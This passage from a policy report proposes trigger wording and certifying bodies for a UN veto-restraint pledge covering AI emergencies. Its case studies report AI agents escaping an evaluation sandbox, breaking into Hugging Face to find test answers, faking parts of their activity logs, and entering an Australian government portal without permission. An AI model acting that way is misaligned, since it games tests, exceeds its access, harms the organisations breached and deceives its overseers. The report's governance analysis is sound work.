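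The wording also leaves out misuse, because an AI system that helps a terrorist is doing what its user wants. Misuse needs its own clause, which could use the phrase "expert-level assistance" from the American laws, where it applies to making or releasing weapons of mass destruction.

### A capability threshold

A pledge could apply earlier still, once an AI model is able to cause a catastrophe:

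> A developer or government has found that an AI model can carry out a major cyberattack on its own, or can guide a non-expert in making a biological weapon.

Many laws and proposals use the computing power used in training as a rough substitute for capability because it is easier to measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews thresholds ranging from 10²¹ operations in a proposed treaty to 10²⁶ in an American executive order under President Biden. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵. The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest, which suggests that nobody knows where the danger begins. Any threshold also goes out of date, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

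Direct tests of capability have a different weakness. Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and her colleagues, argues that passing a test of dangerous skills does not necessarily make a model dangerous, although a model that fails is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model may answer hard biology questions but be little help to someone trying to make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting with evidence that would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts do better with the model's help, and working back to practical tests.

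Even with better tests, capability would be a poor trigger for suspending the veto, because a model's capabilities persist. By 25 August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had said that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold, meaning it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. A capability trigger would have suspended the veto on AI that month and for as long as the model existed, which in effect means permanently.

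Capability thresholds are better suited to preparation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how the EU's code of practice asks companies to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier so that authorities can plan. Governments could also use these estimates to draft a resolution in advance.

### Breach of an agreed rule

The closest relative of the atrocity trigger would be a rule that states had accepted and one of them had broken:

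> A state has broken an agreed limit on the training of AI systems, or has let a company on its territory break it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains such a limit. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under official monitoring. Inspectors would locate and monitor the specialised chips that training requires. A breach of these limits is relatively easy to define and check, and it would occur well before any disaster.

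No such treaty exists, however, and its proposers write that the political will for it is missing. Its limit on computing power would also be strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much as the treaty would allow. A trigger based on a breach also means that there is again a state to blame, and if the draft resolution accuses that state of cheating, its allies have the usual reason to veto.

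Instead of a rule about training, states could agree to warn each other within a fixed time when an AI system on their territory gets into computers in another country. That promise would be smaller and probably easier to obtain, but a late warning is a weak reason to suspend a veto.

### What "imminent" should mean

Any trigger that applies before harm occurs must specify how close the harm has to be. The RAISE Act gives a company 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", but it does not define "imminent". A New York court can settle the word's meaning, but no court could correct a permanent member that used the same ambiguity to justify voting no.

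The usual substitutes are no more precise. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates AI "incidents", which have done harm, from AI "hazards", which might. It defines a serious hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or disaster, as reproduced by the British trade association techUK. Almost anything involving a powerful model meets that definition.

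A numerical trigger would be clearer, but a threshold of "more likely than not" would exclude a 20 per cent chance of a million deaths, which amounts to 200,000 expected deaths. Drafters might therefore multiply the probability by the number of deaths and set the trigger at, say, 1,000 expected deaths. But a one-in-100,000 chance of 100 million deaths would then qualify, and nobody can tell that chance from one a hundred times smaller. The trigger therefore needs a minimum probability that experts have some hope of recognising. One in ten is defensible, because most governments would evacuate a valley if engineers put the chance of a dam failing that high.

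The probability threshold means little without a time limit. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of future AI advances causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. Without a time limit, that estimate alone would always meet a one-in-ten threshold. If the same risk were spread evenly over thirty years, it would come to about 0.03 per cent a month. A trigger that required a one-in-ten chance within thirty days would be met only by a risk more than 300 times greater than this background level.

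Thirty days can be too short, though, if they are counted to the harm itself. A pathogen may take months to spread, and copies of an AI system could sit unused on foreign servers for a year. The time the Council has left to prevent the harm matters more than the time until it occurs. Gomez and colleagues would act before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. A pledge could likewise count the thirty days to the last good chance of stopping the disaster.

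Governments that remember the case for invading Iraq in 2003 will reasonably distrust any loose reading of "imminent". The danger is smaller here because the trigger authorises nothing by itself. It only obliges signatories not to veto a draft resolution, which still needs nine votes to pass.

The evidence should include something people have observed, such as records of an intrusion, stolen weights on a foreign server or samples from patients. Forecasts and laboratory tests can support a finding but should not be enough alone. Some of the evidence should also come from outside the company concerned. The agents in the Hugging Face incident faked parts of their activity logs, according to the news site Mission Local's report on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. Hugging Face had its own record of the break-in, which is the kind of second source a pledge should require.

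### False alarms

Even an accurate trigger will produce mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare enough. Suppose that 100 incidents a year look serious enough for somebody to raise them, and that one real emergency happens every twenty years. The other 1,999 incidents in that period would not be emergencies. If the trigger catches a real emergency 95 per cent of the time and fires wrongly in only 2 per cent of the other cases, it would still produce about 40 false alarms over those twenty years, and at most one correct alarm.

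The trigger would then produce about 40 false alarms (1,999 × 0.02) and about one true one (1 × 0.95). Only about 2.3 per cent of alarms would be real (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 39.98)), so a delegate who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 97 per cent of the time.

These numbers are invented, but 100 candidates a year is plausible. Between July and September 2026, the public learned of at least seven cases in which AI agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Two of these involved Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. Anthropic reported incidents involving three more organisations on 30 July, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. Mission Local reports that a German website was also affected, and that there was at least one case at Meta. Other developers may have had similar incidents and not disclosed them.

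Better evidence could cut the trigger's false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. That would leave two false alarms in twenty years and raise the chance that an alarm is real to about 32 per cent. Drafters could get almost the same result much more easily by adding a condition that reduces the number of candidates. If the trigger applied only where a government could not or would not stop the system, and that left five candidates a year, a 2 per cent false-alarm rate would also produce two false alarms in twenty years.

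Extra conditions may exclude a real emergency. If they lowered the share of real emergencies that the trigger catches from 95 to 80 per cent, the Council would miss one in five. Someone who expects an AI disaster to kill millions could reasonably prefer forty false alarms to that. A false alarm under a veto pledge does fairly little harm, since the draft resolution may still fail to get nine votes. But states stopped obeying the Charter's own duty to abstain once others stopped insisting on it, and a pledge that was falsely triggered twice a year would probably lapse in the same way. The false alarms would also not be random, because rival states have strong reasons to raise alarms about each other's companies.

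### Three test cases

The Hugging Face incident began during an evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards and tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out. Between 10 and 13 July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had a security alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

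A definition of emergency that required harm would not have covered the hack. A California emergency official told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED reports that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The short event trigger would have applied on 10 July at the latest, and arguably on 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet. But nobody could have invoked it against OpenAI before 20 July, when the company worked out that the agents were its own. By then Hugging Face had closed the breach and OpenAI had begun to stop the test runs.

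A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would probably have applied in May or June. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train the main model involved, but says the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its most capable models at the time.

The Australian case looks more like a matter for the UN, because an American company's agent entered a foreign government's computers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to the AI Incident Database, officials said the agent also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

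OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company notified the agency that runs Australia's Medicare by emailing its inbox for public tips. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the incident in a speech at the UN, and three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

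The breach was a serious matter between Australia and OpenAI, but a sensible trigger should not suspend a veto over it. The short event trigger would have suspended the veto. A rule requiring companies to warn a foreign government within 72 hours, the period the RAISE Act sets for reports to New York, would have been more useful, and OpenAI would have broken it by 15 August.

The last case is hypothetical. A small group runs a freely available AI model on its own servers, in a country whose government refuses to let inspectors in. With the model's expert-level help, the group makes a dangerous pathogen and releases it abroad. Doctors notice the outbreak after three weeks, the death toll reaches 1,000 in the second month, and investigators establish the model's role in the sixth month.

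Under the harm trigger, signatories could keep their veto for those six months, because nobody could show before then that AI had contributed. The short event trigger would never fire, because the model obeyed its users. If it included a clause on weapons assistance, it might fire before the release, but only if an informant or an intelligence service discovered the assistance. A capability trigger would fire when someone first showed that the model could help a non-expert, perhaps a year earlier, but it would give no warning of this particular attack.

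The Council could treat the outbreak itself as a threat to the peace, as it did with Ebola, whatever its cause. The AI finding would matter if the Council wanted to force the host country to cut off the servers before the group made a second pathogen.

| Trigger | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Australian portal, June 2026 | Hypothetical pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done (over 1,000 deaths or $20 billion) | Does not fire | Does not fire | Fires in the sixth month, once investigators prove the AI link |
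| Dangerous event (outside the developer's control) | Fires on 10 July or earlier, but nobody can invoke it against OpenAI until 20 July | Fires on 19 June, but Australia learns of it only in September | Does not fire without a clause on weapons assistance |
| Capability threshold | Fires in August, over a different model, and stays on | Fires in August, with no link to the breach | Fires perhaps a year before the attack and stays on |
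| Breach of an agreed rule | No rule exists; a training limit would probably fire in May or June | No rule exists; a 72-hour warning rule would fire in mid-August | Fires only if a state or company has broken a rule |

### A combined wording

No single trigger handles all three cases well. The event trigger comes closest, provided that it has a clause for misuse, a minimum scale and a condition about the host government. Put together, the text might read:

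> An AI system is operating outside the control of its developer, or is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a weapon of mass destruction, and the government of a state where it runs cannot or will not stop it. The system has contributed to more than 1,000 deaths, or has at least a one-in-ten chance of doing so unless the Council acts within thirty days. The evidence includes direct observation of the system or its effects, and some of it comes from a source other than the developer.

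This wording would not have suspended the veto over Hugging Face or the Australian portal. Nobody could have shown a one-in-ten chance of a thousand deaths in either case, and neither needed an order from the Council. It could suspend the veto in the pandemic case before the release, if someone discovered what the group was doing. It would also do so if agents like those at OpenAI spread to hospital networks in several countries and one of the governments refused to disconnect them. The wording no longer includes a money threshold, because a purely financial loss is a poor reason to override a government's objection.

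The wording has gaps, some of them deliberate. It does not cover slow harm across a large population. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That problem is grave, but it involves no single event for the Council to stop. The wording also excludes a 1 per cent chance of ten million deaths, which is far worse, by expected deaths, than a one-in-ten chance of a thousand. Anyone chiefly worried about extinction will find this hard to accept. Lowering the minimum probability to 1 per cent would be the obvious compromise, though it would cause more false alarms.

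The trigger also leaves a gap for governments' own use of AI weapons. An AI weapon that works as its army intends is still under its developer's control, so the trigger would apply only if it was helping to make a weapon of mass destruction. The 2015 pledges cover an army that uses the weapon for atrocity crimes, but no pledge covers one that uses it to invade a neighbour without committing atrocities.

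Better drafting cannot help if nobody knows about the emergency in time. OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible, and Australia did not hear about its portal for 83 days. A thirty-day chance to prevent a disaster could pass before anyone outside the company knew about the danger.

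## Choosing who certifies that the emergency exists

Whatever the trigger, someone has to decide whether a case meets it, for example whether an AI system has a one-in-ten chance of killing a thousand people. A permanent member protecting an ally will be tempted to put the chance at one in twenty. The ACT Code would allow that, because each signatory judges the facts for itself. The French proposal of 2013 would take the decision away from the permanent members, which makes it the better starting point for an AI pledge, although nobody has put it into practice.

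### Fifty states and the Secretary-General

Fabius set out the procedure in a newspaper article, and the Atlantic Council's *France Calls for Major Powers to Voluntarily Limit Their UN Veto* quotes its main steps. At least fifty UN members ask the Secretary-General to "determine the nature of the crime". He investigates and gives his opinion. If he finds that a mass crime is taking place, the permanent members suspend their vetoes at once, without a further vote.

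Requiring fifty signatures keeps a few aggrieved states from invoking the pledge whenever they like and gives the Secretary-General some political cover. Immediate effect also matters, because without it the five permanent members could spend weeks arguing about whether his opinion was sound.

Fifty is a fairly low threshold. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, notes that this is only about a quarter of the UN's members. The African group alone has 54, so a single region could start the procedure. Evans would have required at least five signatures from each of the UN's five regional groups. This rule would be useful for AI, because a request signed only by America's allies, or only by China's friends, would look like an attack on a competitor's industry.

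According to Security Council Report, France later considered letting the Secretary-General start the process on his own initiative or at the suggestion of the UN's human rights chief, as well as at the request of fifty states. An AI pledge needs a second route even more, because at first perhaps only one government knows that an AI system has got into its hospitals, whereas fifty governments can all read reports of a massacre. That government should be able to ask for a ruling alone, and the other signatures could follow while the certifier works.

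### "How would he decide?"

According to Firstpost's *Security Council urged to spare veto in matters involving genocides* (2014), Russia's representative asked at a meeting of foreign ministers in New York in September 2014 how Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, would determine what counts as a mass atrocity. The representative added that the veto had repeatedly protected the Council from "doubtful undertakings". China's representative suggested that Council members consult each other fully so that disputed drafts never reach a vote, which would have kept the matter among the five permanent members.

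Russia had already vetoed several drafts on Syria and had its own reasons for asking, but the question was fair. The French text named the person who would decide but did not specify how they would do so.

Evans offered a partial answer four months later. He thought it unwise to make the Secretary-General rule on crimes, since the Secretary-General might later have to mediate between the parties. Evans would have given the decision to the office of the UN's special advisers on genocide and the responsibility to protect, which had specialist staff. His plan would still have required the fifty signatures, and the Secretary-General would only have passed the result to the Council. Evans also listed other candidates, including the International Court of Justice, which he dismissed as far too slow. In a similar plan published by the World Economic Forum (2015), the Secretary-General and the advisers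 would communicate the finding together.

This deals with the method better than with Russia's distrust, because the Secretary-General appoints the advisers. Russia does have a say in the choice of Secretary-General, since any permanent member can veto the appointment, as the United States did in 1996 to deny Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term. But that veto would give a Secretary-General who hopes for a second term a reason to go easy on all five permanent members, including the two with the leading AI companies.

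Chemical weapons investigations offer a better answer to Russia. Since the late 1980s the Secretary-General has been able to send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack at a member state's request, without asking the Council. Syria made such a request in March 2013, but because of negotiations over access the team did not reach Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, rockets filled with sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta. The team confirmed the use of sarin in a report of 16 September, 26 days after the attack. It had been asked to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, and it did not say who had used them. An AI certifier could work under the same limit, because the combined trigger does not require anyone to be at fault.

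Governments, however, have been reluctant to give the Secretary-General wider emergency powers. In 2021 António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and others when a shock hits many countries at once. In 2023 he set out the details, listing destructive activity in cyberspace among the possible shocks and asking for standing authority to decide when to convene the platform. In the Pact for the Future of 2024, member states instead asked him to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within his existing authority and in consultation with them. Governments that would not let him decide when to convene the platform are unlikely to let him suspend a veto on his own judgement.

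### Who has the evidence

Much of the best evidence in an AI emergency would be activity logs and model weights on a company's servers, and normally only national authorities can force the company to hand these over. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries after the Hugging Face incident. No UN body has comparable powers. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, and OpenAI has backed a proposal in Congress for mandatory independent checks, according to *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026). These evaluators may be the first outsiders to see an emergency coming, but the two American companies' promises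 do not give them access to Chinese companies.

A certifier needs legal powers mainly to obtain evidence. Because the veto pledge is voluntary, its signatories can agree to accept certification from any body they choose, even one without legal powers. They could name an existing group of scientists now without amending any treaty.

### The Scientific Panel

The UN already has such a group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 from over 2,600 applicants. They serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. UN officials provide the Panel's secretariat but do not approve its findings.

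The Panel's mandate is narrow. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), members assess "existing research" on AI in an annual report and, when they think it necessary, in shorter thematic briefs. They may not prescribe policy or deal with military AI. They cannot demand a company's records or send anyone to inspect a server. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes the Panel as a global early-warning system but says it will not set rules or enforce standards.

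In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did something close to certifying an incident. Its first thematic brief examined the Hugging Face break-in, using the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and other research. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions that could lead to loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it. The Panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Council's responsibility.

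Two features of the brief raise doubts about the Panel as certifier. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* came out on 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. According to its summary page, the members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. That was sensible for a scientific review, but a trigger with a one-in-ten threshold and a thirty-day limit would require both estimates, though for one particular system rather than AI in general.

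Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticize the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objecting that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. Nguyen and her colleagues similarly criticize talk of "rogue" agents. Both groups may well be right about who was responsible, but that matters less to a certifier, who has to establish that a system is dangerous and that nobody is stopping it. Tucker and colleagues also call the Panel opaque. That criticism would matter more, because a permanent member looking for a reason to ignore a finding would repeat it.

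Giving the Panel this role could also weaken its authority. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former negotiator on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, says such scientific panels depend on a fragile balance. Scientists need freedom from political influence, while governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and panels that lose this balance lose their authority. At present, a government that dislikes the Panel's conclusions can ignore them. If those conclusions could suspend a veto, governments would take much more interest in who the next 40 members are.

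### Inspectors and national institutes

Inspectors authorized by a treaty would have much better access. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not secretly building nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Inspectors' findings go to a board of 35 governments. Thirteen seats are for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms. If the board thinks a state is breaking its obligations, it can refer the case to the Security Council, but the agency cannot impose penalties itself.

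The board did this with Iran. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then found violations. On 4 February 2006 the board voted by 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, which imposed its first sanctions that December. All five permanent members sit on the board, where none has a veto, and all five voted for both the referral and the sanctions. The process gave Russia and China several years of inspection findings to rely on, and time to decide that they could accept the result.

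An AI emergency would not allow four years. Inspectors also need the cooperation of the state they are inspecting. Since Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, IAEA inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Russia halted American inspections under the New START arms treaty in 2022. Companies' secrets are another obstacle, and concern about them once led the United States to reject a plan for checking compliance with the biological weapons ban.

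No AI inspectorate exists, so the nearest substitutes are the national AI security institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. They have technical staff, and some get access to models before release. An institute could also use its government's power to compel evidence. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network of these institutes. China was not a founding member, so a finding from the network against a Chinese company would convince few people in Beijing.

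A joint finding by an American and a Chinese institute would convince almost everyone. But if the pledge required both to agree, either government could recreate the veto by telling its institute to say no. A majority vote by a larger group of institutes, with the American and Chinese ones as ordinary members, would be safer.

### Leaving it to governments

The General Assembly could certify an emergency by vote. No state has a veto there, and a two-thirds majority would be hard to dismiss as a Western or Chinese manoeuvre. The Assembly can also act fairly quickly. On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia invaded Ukraine, it condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5. But the invasion was plain to everyone, whereas most of the 193 delegations have no means of judging whether an AI system is copying itself. They would probably vote with their allies or follow experts they trusted. Certification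 would therefore still need a technical finding, to which the Assembly's vote would add legitimacy.

The permanent members could also keep the decision for themselves. The United States and China would probably have the best information, since they have large intelligence services and legal power over the leading companies, but they would also have the strongest reasons to deny an emergency. Evans mentions a compromise suggested by an American task force on genocide, under which a veto would count only if three permanent members agreed to it. For AI, this rule would heavily favour the Western members, because the United States, the United Kingdom and France could block a resolution together, while China and Russia would need a third member.

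| Candidate | Access to evidence | Independence | Technical skill | Speed | Legal mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General | Whatever states and companies give him | Moderate; any permanent member can block a second term | Would have to borrow experts | Days, if experts are on call | Can bring any threat to the peace to the Council, but cannot compel evidence |
| Scientific Panel | Published research and voluntary disclosures | High | High | 67 days for its first brief on an incident | Civilian AI only, no investigative powers |
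| National institutes acting together | Good where their governments cooperate | Low individually, better as a group | High | Possibly days | National law only |
| Treaty inspectorate | Potentially the best, if states let it in | Moderate; governments sit on its board | High | Days for inspectors, perhaps months for a board | None until states agree on a treaty |
| General Assembly vote | None of its own | Political, but with no veto | Very little | About a week | Can recommend but not order |
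| Permanent members | Very good for the United States and China | Very low | High in some of the five | Hours | Already control their own votes |

No candidate has both good access to the evidence and real independence. Of the existing bodies, the institutes and the Panel complement each other best, because the institutes have better access and the Panel is more independent of any one government.

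### Vetoing the certifier

A permanent member that dislikes a certifier's findings may be able to abolish the certifier. In 2015 the Council, with Russia's support, created a team to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. Two days later the investigators blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia objected that they had never visited the town. On 16 and 17 November it vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate, so the team closed down. An AI certifier that worked from a company's logs without seeing the machines would face the same objection, and it would be partly justified.

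The monitors of sanctions on North Korea lost their mandate in a similar way when Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024. Their last report, about 600 pages long, documented violations by Russia itself (Kenyon 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*).

The Iran panel never produced a report. The Council's sanctions on Iran came back into force in September 2025, along with the authority for a panel of experts. Guterres proposed members, but the Council never approved them. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate by a year. The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, accused them of trying to stifle reports on their own activities and said that appointments to other panels had also been delayed or refused. According to Anadolu, Russia argued that the resolution behind the nuclear deal had expired in October 2025, leaving no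 legal basis for the meeting, let alone the panel.

Whoever was right about the law, the panel had already failed before the veto because it had no members, so a promise not to veto its mandate would not have saved it. An AI pledge would do better to choose a certifier that the Council neither renews nor staffs.

States have built such bodies after losing a vote in the Council. In June 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a treaty body where the Council's permanent members have no veto, voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Eleven countries have monitored the North Korea sanctions since October 2024 through a team outside the UN. All eleven are Western states or American allies, so Russia and China can dismiss their reports more easily than a UN panel's.

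The Scientific Panel is fairly safe by this test, because the General Assembly appoints its members. It is most vulnerable in 2027, when the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. The Council is unlikely to offer anything better. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* finds too little agreement among the permanent members to create a new body for AI, and recommends regular briefings and better use of existing experts instead. Guterres asked for more on 24 November 2026, when he told the Council that states need common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

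### How many certifiers

Evans's double requirement combined a technical judgement with a political one. An AI pledge could also use two technical certifiers, but the effect would depend on whether both had to agree.

Suppose there are two certifiers whose mistakes are unrelated, and each wrongly declares an emergency in 5 per cent of cases where none exists and misses 20 per cent of real emergencies. If the pledge requires both to agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But both recognise only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of real emergencies, so the pair misses 36 per cent. If either certifier is enough, the pair misses only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, but the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75 per cent.

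A third certifier allows a compromise. If any two of the three are enough to certify an emergency, the false-alarm rate is about 0.7 per cent and the miss rate about 10 per cent, both much lower than with a single certifier.

The next table applies these rates to a trigger narrow enough to produce five candidates a year, or 100 over twenty years, of which one is a real emergency.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms in 20 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
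|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 5% | 20% | 5.0 | 14% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 36% | 0.2 | 72% |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 4% | 9.7 | 9% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 10% | 0.7 | 56% |

A government worried about abuse would want two certifiers who must both agree that an emergency exists, while one worried about extinction would want either certifier's finding to be enough. Requiring agreement from two of three certifiers looks like the best compromise. It also prevents any single certifier from blocking a finding, which matters if a government has influence over one of them.

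The results depend heavily on the certifiers' mistakes being unrelated, and in practice they often would not be. A second certifier is far less useful if it only rereads the first one's sources. The Scientific Panel relied on company disclosures and METR's investigation for its brief on Hugging Face, so an error in those sources could have misled both the Panel and METR. Suppose that 2 of each certifier's 5 percentage points of false alarms come from faulty evidence that both use. Requiring both to agree would then leave a false-alarm rate of about 2.1 per cent, more than eight times the 0.25 per cent calculated above.

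The pledge could name three small teams, one chosen by the Scientific Panel, one by a group of national institutes and one by the Secretary-General from a list of experts agreed in advance. The Secretary-General would deliver their findings to the Council, as Evans wanted, but would not have to make the ruling himself.

### The clock

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the best-known procedure for declaring an international emergency. Its Director-General decides after hearing a committee of experts, and does not need the consent of the country where the outbreak began. WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree, so the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited. He declared an emergency on 30 January, after the committee met again. By then there were 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of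 them outside China.

That took thirty days, with the help of a permanent staff, a legal duty on states to report and a century and a half of international cooperation on epidemics. If an AI certifier also took thirty days, the Council would vote on day 60, a month after the trigger's thirty-day window had closed. The other thirty days would be three for the developer to report the incident, seven to collect fifty signatures and twenty to negotiate a resolution, about as long as Bahrain spent on the Hormuz draft.

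Everyone could move faster in an emergency. If the report took one day, the signatures one, the certifiers two and the Council one, the vote would come on day five. If diplomats collected signatures and drafted the resolution while the certifiers worked, the whole process would take a little over three days.

Even that may be too slow. The Hugging Face break-in lasted about three days, so a similar incident could be over before the Council voted. A pledge that worked only for slower emergencies would miss some of the cases people worry about most.

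The Scientific Panel has warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence about AI is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). One remedy is to certify in two stages. Any one of the three teams could make a provisional finding within a day, and this would suspend the veto for ten days. The finding would lapse unless a second team confirmed it within those ten days.

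At the error rates assumed above, the first stage would miss fewer than 1 per cent of real emergencies (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Its false-alarm rate would be about 14 per cent, or some fourteen false provisional findings in twenty years. Most of these would lapse within ten days, and the Council would not have to adopt anything in the meantime.

If the Council did adopt a resolution, the resolution should expire when the provisional finding does. An order without an end date stays in force until the Council repeals it, and any permanent member can veto the repeal. A state that had abstained because of a false alarm might then be unable to get the order lifted.

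## Deciding which resolutions must be let through

Even after the certifiers confirm an emergency, Council members could disagree about whether to ask the host government for its records or bomb the data centre. A pledge therefore has to specify which draft resolutions its signatories will let through.

### "Credible" drafts and majority support

The ACT Code covers only "credible" drafts, but neither its text in the United Nations letter nor ACT Group's explanatory note defines the word. The drafters probably left it open on purpose, since they did explain other terms. For example, they added a footnote explaining that "war crimes" refers in particular to those committed under a plan or on a large scale.

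Britain promised in the UK Government's *I'm proud to say that the United Kingdom is signing up* never to vote against "credible Security Council action" to stop mass atrocities. A draft might not be "credible" because its sponsors have a hidden motive, which was Britain's worry, or because its measures would not work.

Richard Illingworth, a politics researcher, would drop the word "credible" from the pledge. In *Responsible Veto Restraint* (2020), he argues that if the word stays, members will keep disagreeing about drafts and vetoing them, as they do now. He is probably right, but Britain made the word a condition of joining.

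An AI pledge could replace "credible" with more specific tests. The 2001 ICISS report set several conditions for military intervention, including right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects of success. For an order against an AI system, engineers could judge some of these, such as whether the order would probably work and whether a milder one would be enough. The certifying teams could attach their answers to their finding. Only governments could judge the sponsors' motives, so a signatory would keep some discretion on that question.

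The ICISS report *The Responsibility to Protect* also set a limit, asking permanent members not to obstruct "what would otherwise be a majority resolution". This excludes almost nothing, since any draft that fails only because of a veto already has at least nine of the fifteen votes.

With a higher threshold of at least eleven supporters, a hostile draft would rarely qualify for the pledge. But five members could then release the signatories from the pledge by withholding support. Sponsors would also have to secure eleven supporters before the vote, so that signatories know whether the pledge applies. The higher threshold suits sanctions or force, where mistakes are hard to undo, better than an urgent order to disconnect some servers.

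In October 2013 France proposed suspending the veto "with regard to" a mass crime. As Jeangène Vilmer points out, this could have shielded from veto a draft that helped the perpetrators, for example by halting an International Criminal Court investigation for no good reason. Britain suggested covering only action "purporting to prevent or end" the crimes, and French drafts since 2014 have referred to protecting populations from them. Limiting the proposal by purpose in this way is better, although sponsors can claim a good purpose for almost any text.

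### Libya in 2011

Opponents of veto restraint often cite the March 2011 resolution on Libya, which Russia and China chose not to veto. The Council had imposed an arms embargo and frozen assets in February, after Muammar Gaddafi's government attacked protesters. By mid-March his forces were closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city.

The United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya, Authorizing 'All Necessary Measures'* (2011) reports that the Council adopted resolution 1973 on 17 March by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution banned flights over Libya and authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Russia's delegate, Vitaly Churkin, complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the measures, how, or within what limits. China also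 had unanswered questions, but let the resolution pass out of regard for the Arab League and the African Union.

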